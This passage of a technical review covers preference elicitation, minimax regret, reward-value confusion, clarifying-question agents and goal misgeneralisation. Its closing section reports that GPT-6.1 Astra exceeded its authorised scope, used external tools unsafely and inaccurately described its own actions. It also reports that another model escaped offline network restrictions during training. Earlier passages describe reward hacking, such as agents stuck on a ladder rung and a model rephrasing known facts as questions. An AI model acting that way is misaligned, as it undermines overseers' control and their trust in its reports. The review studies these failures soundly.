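| Figures on screen | Regret | 43, 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training, same game | Partial return | 10, 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training, same game | Regret | 10, 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, new game | Partial return | 10, 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
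| Training, new game | Regret | 10, 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Reworded question | Partial return | 9, 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Reworded question | Regret | 9, 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |

In all four experiments, the regret model predicted the control groups' answers more accurately than partial return did, by 7 to 15 percentage points. But it still mispredicted 27% to 44% of them, so a system that treated every answer as a strict constraint on regret would often exclude the true reward.

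Showing the figures worked well for both models, but developers could not do this in practice because calculating them requires the true reward. Training also worked in the same game, but it worked only for partial return in the new game. Participants trained to use regret in the new game found it harder to concentrate and rated themselves worse at working out the figure, although they agreed more with the principle. Rewording the question had a small but statistically significant effect for partial return and no significant effect for regret.

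After training in the same game, people gave answers that followed partial return more closely than the control group's did, but those answers produced worse reward functions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the partial return model's failure to identify the true reward in some tasks.

They also tried rewording the question in a version of the game with random events. Neither wording significantly moved answers towards the intended model, and one significantly moved them towards a different model.

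Most of the groups were very small, and in the statistical tests the researchers treated each answer as a separate sample even though one person gave as many as 50. They also excluded 19 of the 49 people in the same-game training experiment and 33 of the 60 in the first rewording experiment for failing checks of attention or understanding, but real users may be no more attentive than the people excluded.

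The researchers had taught participants the rewards, so they could check whether the training changed how people expressed those rewards. With real users, nobody knows the true reward, so it would be hard to tell whether training had clarified their preferences or distorted them. Participants trained to use partial return in the same game rated their agreement with it at an average of 4.2 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for those trained to use regret. Fixed instructions prevent the system from steering the answers, but they can still lead people to give answers they don't agree with.

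### Mistaking value for reward

Regan and Boutilier warned that people may confuse reward with value, and left the problem open. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* shows how serious this confusion could be, using the earlier example of a system that stays in an intermediate state and never reaches its goal. The true reward is M at the goal, −1 in the intermediate state and 0 in the ordinary state. When the system returns to the ordinary state, each attempt to leave it succeeds with probability ε.

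The paper defines a proxy as confusing reward with value to degree β if, apart from changes of scale and the addition of a constant, it equals

(1 − β) · r + β · V*,

where r is the true reward and V* is the value of each state under the best policy.

Suppose M is 100 and ε is 1 in 1,000. The best policy goes to the goal whenever it can, and earns about 0.1 per step on average. The intermediate state is one step from the goal, so its value is about 99 higher than the ordinary state's. If β is 2%, the proxy reward for the intermediate state is about 1 instead of −1. The best policy under the proxy therefore stays there forever. Its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest average any policy can have.

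The paper proves that the same thing happens for any fixed β above 0 if M is large enough and ε is small enough. A small β does not necessarily mean a small error in the reward. In this example, 2% of the value outweighs the whole penalty for being in the intermediate state.

This can happen even when someone sensibly judges a clip by the reward it contains plus the value of the state it ends in. If the system is designed as though only the reward in the clip counts, it will treat some of that value as reward. With unlimited comparisons of single steps from the same starting points, covering all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant, so β is 1.

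When clips start in the same state and nothing happens by chance, this way of judging them is the same as the regret preference model. So the evidence that people judge clips this way is also a reason to expect systems that assume partial return to treat value as reward.

In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, for example, a player has to use a ladder to reach a key. Agents trained on a reward learned from human feedback climbed to the top rung and stayed there, because the reward model rewarded them for being about to succeed. The paper also describes a hypothetical AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Patients practise resisting a compulsion, at first for a minute and later for longer. A system rewarded for each short success could keep repeating the first exercise, since a cured patient would stop coming.

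The theorem covers only the three-state example, and the paper acknowledges that its definition of confusion is probably too strict to fit real reward models exactly. The courier is less vulnerable because each trip ends, so it cannot stay in an intermediate state. It would be more vulnerable if it earned a reward for approaching a customer's door and could drive back and forth.

A system can reduce the problem by asking about complete outcomes, as in the heart-transplant study. In the three-state example, it could ask whether the user prefers 1,000 steps that include one arrival at the goal or 1,000 steps in the intermediate state with no arrival. The user then has no reason to give credit for being close to the goal. But a description of an outcome includes only the effects someone thought to list. If the courier's questions mention only minutes and flower beds, the user's answers will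 not reveal anything about the neighbour.

### Checking for contradictions

Showing the user what happens on each route could reveal the neighbour. The user with w = 10 would choose to go across rather than take the edge, which in the robot's model implies that w is below 5. They would also choose the long way round over the edge, which implies that w is above 30. No value of w fits both answers, so the robot can tell that either an answer or its model is wrong.

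A model of noisy answers can hide this warning. Under Bradley-Terry, with one minute as one unit of reward, the value of w that best fits these two answers is about 3.6. The system would then treat the preference for the long way round as a mistake, even though the model gives that answer a probability of only 0.5%. Before using the fitted value, the system should check whether the answers are so improbable under the model that they cast doubt on it.

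Answers to bound queries cannot contradict each other when every threshold lies within the remaining range, because either answer leaves some possible values of w. To catch mistakes, the robot must sometimes ask a question whose answer the remaining range already implies. After the user mistakenly answers no to "at least 5", it could ask, "Over five trips, would you give up 20 minutes to save four flower beds?" A user with w = 10 should say yes, which contradicts the first answer. The robot could then discard both answers and take the edge, which has a calculated maximum regret of 4 and a true loss of 0.

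The robot cannot detect a consistent misunderstanding by repeating a question, and even a contradiction does not show which assumption is wrong. In the neighbour's case, the robot could take the long way round, which has a true regret of 0, and ask the user what is wrong with the edge. Someone may then have to add the neighbour to the reward function before the robot can calculate regret correctly.

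## What carries over to language models

A user can say whether a flower bed is worth at least 20 minutes, but nobody could answer the same kind of question about a weight in a reward model for text, because no single weight stands for anything a user would recognise. Such a model can also have hundreds of millions of weights. Listing the possible policies is infeasible too, because a language model can give far too many different responses to a single prompt.

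In one way, though, language models make regret easier to calculate. If the system answers each prompt once, a whole response can count as a single action. The visitation frequency of a response is then its probability, and the calculation doesn't require a model of the environment. The regret for a prompt is the true reward of the best response minus the average true reward of the responses the system gives.

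### Regret without questions

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) builds a training method on this simplification. The method, distributionally robust regret optimisation, searches for the policy with the smallest maximum regret over the set of reward functions close to the learned one. The designer chooses the size of this set as an estimate of how wrong the learned reward might be, whereas Regan and Boutilier derive their feasible set from the user's answers.

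For one prompt, let rᵢ be the learned reward of response i, πᵢ the probability that the policy gives it, and δ the budget, which is the total error allowed. A reward function that gives the responses rewards sᵢ is in the set if

Σ |sᵢ − rᵢ| ≤ δ.

The full definition allows probability distributions over reward functions and limits their Wasserstein distance from the learned reward. This distance measures how far probability must move, at minimum, to turn one distribution into another. Only the average reward of each response affects regret, so the definition reduces to this inequality.

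The adversary can do its worst by spending the whole budget on raising one response, k. The best achievable reward becomes rₖ + δ, while the policy's own value rises by only δ · πₖ. The maximum regret is therefore

δ + max over i of (rᵢ − δ · πᵢ) − Σ πᵢ · rᵢ.

The adversary picks a response that has a high learned reward but that the policy rarely gives. Regan and Boutilier needed a mixed-integer program to find the adversary's best reply, whereas here it takes one line of arithmetic per prompt.

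Suppose a prompt has three possible responses with learned rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0, and the budget is 1. If the policy always gives the first response, the adversary raises the second to 1.8, and the regret is 0.8. If the policy gives the first two with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, raising either one by 1 causes a regret of 0.48, which is the lowest worst-case regret any policy can achieve.

| Policy | Average learned reward | Lowest possible value | Maximum regret |
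|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first response | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| First 60% of the time, second 40% | 0.92 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| First and second equally often | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Maximin selects the even split, because its adversary lowers the reward of whichever response the policy relies on most. The regret rule keeps more of the learned ranking and gives the best response 60% of the time instead of 50%. Wang and colleagues prove that if the learned reward ranks every response correctly, the regret rule's policy collects at least as much true reward as maximin's.

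The budget determines how much the policy hedges. With a budget of 0.2 or less, no reward function in the set ranks the second response above the first, so the policy always gives the first. With a budget of 10, it gives the three responses about 37%, 35% and 27% of the time, which is close to choosing uniformly at random.

Asking the user one question would work better than any hedge. If the user says which of the first two responses is better, the system can always give that one, and with a budget of 1 its maximum regret falls from 0.48 to 0. But the answer applies only to this prompt. A reward model can extend the user's judgement to other prompts, but with no bound on its error there.

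The guarantee needs a limit on the reward model's largest error. Under Wang and colleagues' formulas, the maximum regret is the same if the adversary can change every reward by up to half the budget, so a budget of 1 covers any reward model that is within 0.5 of the true reward on every response. The error must stay within this limit even on responses that nobody has checked.

### Turning regret into a training bonus

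The formula gives the best policy for each prompt separately, but a language model uses the same weights for all prompts and can sample only a few responses to each. Wang and colleagues therefore turn the formula into a bonus. The simplest version adds δ to the reward of the sampled response with the highest rᵢ − δ · πᵢ. If the model almost always gives the first response in the example, the second response gets a reward of 1.8 whenever it appears, so training makes the second more likely.

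A smoother version divides the bonus among the sampled responses in proportion to

exp((rᵢ − δ · πᵢ) / τ),

where a higher τ spreads it more evenly. In the version that worked best, the budget also grows as the model moves away from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, because the reward model's errors are likely to grow too. There is no KL penalty. The bonus is an addition to GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a standard training method that samples several responses to each prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average.

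Wang and colleagues trained a language model with about 500 million parameters, sampling 16 responses to each prompt. They measured improvement over the starting model with a scorer that was not used to update the policy, and averaged the results over five runs. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an older method than GRPO, trains a second network to estimate values.

| Method | Highest held-out score | Learned reward at that point |
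|---|---|---|
| Regret, smooth bonus and growing budget | 1.43 | 2.53 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| Regret, simplest bonus | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 | 2.55 |

Optimising for the worst case did much worse than ignoring the uncertainty, which supports using regret rather than maximin. But the simplest regret bonus also did slightly worse than GRPO and PPO, so the gain depends on the refinements.

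The held-out scorer is itself a reward model. Wang and colleagues also used it to label the 20,000 pairs of responses with which they tuned the training reward, and to tune their method's settings. The scores therefore show how highly one neural network rated each method's responses, and no people judged the responses. Each score is also the highest from its run, and a developer without such a scorer would not know when to stop the run. The methods did about equally well when the training reward agreed with the scorer on 95.2% of pairs instead of 85.7%.

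The guarantee no longer holds after training, because the 16 samples may not include the response that the adversary would choose, and the scores are averages, not bounds on regret. Minimax regret here is a way to train a more cautious model, but it can no longer be used to decide when the system has asked enough questions.

### Interviews by language models

Language models can also write the questions. Regan and Boutilier's system can ask only about rewards already in its model, but a language model can ask about anything it can put into words. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) called this generative active task elicitation and tested it with GPT-4.

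GPT-4 interviewed people for up to five minutes and then predicted their judgements on new examples. The topics were which online articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. Depending on the group, GPT-4 asked yes-or-no questions, asked open-ended ones, or made up examples for people to judge. Other groups wrote a paragraph describing their preferences or labelled existing examples. The study had 388 participants.

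The interviews led to better predictions than the written paragraphs in most comparisons. Yes-or-no questions led to better predictions on all three topics, although the study was too small to establish the difference for stealing bread. People generally found the interviews no more mentally demanding than writing, and often less. The paragraphs were sometimes wrong. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu.

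An open-ended question might have revealed the courier's neighbour, which bound queries cannot do. But GPT-4 chose its questions only by following an instruction to make them informative and easy to answer, and it stopped when time ran out. The method does not calculate how much worse off the remaining uncertainty could leave the user.

Developers have since trained models to ask clarifying questions. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) describes STaR-GATE, which teaches a model to seek more information when a task is ambiguous. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models guided only by a prompt either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. Their method instead rewards a question according to how much the user's reply raises the probability that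 a fixed reference model assigns to the correct answer. A second reward depends on whether the request was ambiguous. The method works only for training requests whose correct answers the developers already know.

### When a question is worth the interruption

Some systems weigh the value of a question against the burden of asking it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes an agent that assigns probabilities to the user's possible goals. It compares the expected reward of acting now with the expected reward of acting after an answer, minus a penalty for asking. The robot in an assistance game makes the same kind of comparison.

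In the earlier example where 90% of the courier's users have w = 0 and 10% have w = 40, going across has an expected value of 6 minutes. If the user tells the robot the true w, the expected value rises to 9, so asking is worthwhile if it takes the user less than 3 minutes. If only one user in 1,000 has w = 40, knowing w adds only about 2 seconds on average. The robot would then normally go across without asking, and the user with w = 40 would lose 30 minutes.

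The agent looks only one question ahead because it assumes it will act as soon as it has an answer. It can therefore miss a question that helps only by making a second one more useful, such as asking the courier's user about 20 minutes. A language model also proposes the actions and simulates the user's answer, so the estimate can be wrong if the simulated user differs from the real one.

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar rule on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives, scoring up to 1.36 utility points higher when questions carried a high penalty. Designers using the rule do not have to choose a confidence threshold for each task.

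*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) uses regret more directly, to grade questions. In its test, an agent must produce a plan from incomplete records, and an operator who holds the missing facts answers only questions about specific objects. Each decision is an optimisation problem, so a solver can label every missing fact with its regret, and researchers can calculate whether a question was worth asking rather than rely on opinion. These labels are available because the test's designers know the true conditions, whereas an agent working for a real user has no such solver.

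These methods aim for good results on average, so they do not give the user a limit on regret. Minimax-regret elicitation does, but Zilberstein and colleagues point out that the limit is available only after the user has answered the questions, and that the number of questions needed to reach a chosen level of regret is not known beforehand.

### Gains and burdens

Asking questions can make a large difference to the quality of an agent's work. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed information from real software issue reports and let a language model ask questions before a separate coding agent began work. GPT-5 played the user and answered from the full report. An issue counted as solved if the agent's changes passed all the tests.

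| Who asked | Questions per issue | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| CLARITI, a small model trained to ask | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full report | 0 | 41.6% |

Asking three questions recovered three-quarters of the loss caused by missing information. CLARITI beat GPT-5 by only three of the 250 issues, but it asked 41% fewer questions. As the number of questions rose, success levelled off and a smaller share of the questions were answerable.

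Questions the user can't answer seem to do harm as well as waste time. When CLARITI was trained without its reward for asking answerable questions, its success rate fell to 24.4%, hardly better than with no questions at all. Even with the reward, the full report could answer only about 37% of CLARITI's questions, as judged by GPT-5.

A reward for good questions can also be misspecified. Vijayvargiya and colleagues had to screen out redundant questions first, because a model could otherwise score well by turning facts in the report into questions. For example, if the report said that the build failed with exit code 1, the model could ask which exit code the build returned. The user can always answer such a question, but the answer gives the agent no new information.

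The user in this study was a program that would answer any number of questions. Real people may not, and some participants in the heart-transplant study gave up after about 8. Simulated users' preferences may also differ from those of real users. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 imitated people well on articles and email addresses, but not on moral questions.

Agents also misjudge when to ask. *LHAW* (2026) used a language model to look for faults in agents' questions on long tasks with missing information. In runs where the agent asked at least one question, GPT-5.2 asked for too much clarification 38% of the time, and Gemini models asked for too little 31% of the time. Across all models, agents asked for too little in 26% of these runs, and in 48% of those that failed. This is consistent with poor questions causing failures, although harder tasks could lead to both.

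Training helps agents ask questions when instructions are vague, but they still sometimes answer without asking. An agent trained with a method called *CLEAT* (2026) asked a question before answering 85.6% of vague instructions, the highest rate among the methods compared. Across vague and clear instructions together, it was right about whether to ask 84% of the time.

*AM-Bench* (2026) found that agents seldom asked when the limits on a task were unclear, and that the estimated gains in compliance from asking were small. It recommends that users state in advance which data an agent may access, which operations it may perform and which changes need approval. This advice is sensible but untested, and it requires users to foresee what the agent might do, which elicitation was supposed to make unnecessary.

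The order of asking and acting matters most for agents that use tools. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) warns that a premature tool action can be an irreversible mistake. In its example, however, the agent asks the user only after its first tool call fails for lack of information. Asking afterwards is harmless if the call was a search, but too late if it deleted a file.

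### A correct reward and the wrong goal

A system trained on a correct reward can still learn the wrong goal. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a trained policy remains competent in new situations but pursues a different goal from the one its reward specified. Suppose a designer trains the courier with the right value of w, but only in gardens where the best route follows a hedge. The courier could learn to follow hedges. It would perform perfectly in training, then trample the flower beds in a new garden where a hedge runs through them. Asking more questions about w would not help, because the designer already had the right value.

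*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies the problem with a simulated mouse that earns a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese in a maze. Suppose the cheese is in the top left corner in all but one of every 1,000 training mazes. A mouse that ignores the cheese and runs to the corner loses at most 0.001 per maze on average. Training that accepts any policy whose average reward is within 0.01 of the best could accept this mouse. If the cheese is usually elsewhere after training, the mouse will nearly always fail.

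Their remedy is also minimax regret, but their adversary picks the environment while the reward function stays fixed. If the mouse runs to the corner, the adversary picks mazes where the cheese is somewhere else. The regret is then close to 1, and training has to correct the behaviour.

The researchers assume that the policy can see which maze it is in, so a single policy can be optimal in every maze and the minimax regret is 0. They prove that a policy whose maximum regret is at most ε performs within ε of the best possible policy on any mixture of those mazes. Maximising average reward gives no such guarantee when the informative mazes are rare enough.

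The experiments compared ordinary training on random mazes with methods that look for high-regret mazes and train on them more often. Ordinary training needed about 10% of mazes to have the cheese away from the corner before the mouse learned to seek it, while 1% was enough for the regret-based methods. The best version worked in three tasks at every nonzero rate tested, down to one maze in 100,000.

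That version used a purpose-built algorithm to calculate the highest possible score in each maze. In a more complicated task with keys and chests, one method that estimated this score from past attempts did worse than ordinary training. The adversary also has to find the informative mazes. When the original training mazes included none, it succeeded only if it could create them by randomly changing existing mazes.

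The experiments used small simulated mazes, so they provide no direct evidence about language models. Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect more capable systems to be better at finding high-regret situations. But calculating regret requires knowing how well a system could have done, which is usually unknown for open-ended tasks given to a language model.

The method also assumes that the reward is correct in the rare situations the adversary finds, which are the ones a designer is least likely to have considered. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real rewards may be wrong there, and they leave treating the goal as uncertain in such cases to future work. Elicitation could fill this gap. The adversary would search for situations where the policy might have high regret, and the system would query the user about what to do in them, much as He and Dragan's system queried designers about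 unfamiliar roads.

### Knowing the limits and keeping to them

Elicitation is for a system that lacks information about what its user wants. A system may also have that information and still do something else. These two cases can be hard to tell apart from outside, as with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October 2026 but shelved the release in late September after internal tests.

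Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorised to do, without checking back for instructions. In some tests it also inaccurately described what it had done. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it sometimes used external tools or services even when this could be unsafe.

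In some of these cases, the model's mistake may have been not asking the user whether it could use a tool. Asking would have helped if the instructions were unclear, but not if they already ruled the tool out. The press accounts describe the pattern but not the individual tests, so they do not show how many cases were of each kind.

The inaccurate accounts are different, because a system should not need to ask whether its user wants the truth. They also undermine elicitation, because a user who doesn't know that the courier destroyed a flower bed cannot object and may approve the same route next time.

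The fault may still lie in the reward OpenAI chose for training, rather than in one that a user failed to explain. Digital Trends reports that the model had improved at avoiding "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to balance this against staying within scope. A training reward that gave too much weight to finishing tasks could produce a model that exceeds its scope. So could goal misgeneralisation, if the training tasks rarely required the model to stop at a limit. OpenAI planned to investigate the cause.

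If the reward was at fault, it was up to the designers to decide how much a finished task is worth compared with a broken limit. This is like deciding how many minutes a flower bed is worth, except that users may not want to trade off permission at all. Zhang and colleagues' locked features would suit such users better, because the robot may not change a locked feature, however much time that would save.

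A planned restriction still has to work in practice. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* also describes an incident on 20 September with a different OpenAI model, which was supposed to work offline during training. It got round the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. The developers had already decided that the model should stay offline, so they needed a restriction that worked and a faster way to stop the run.
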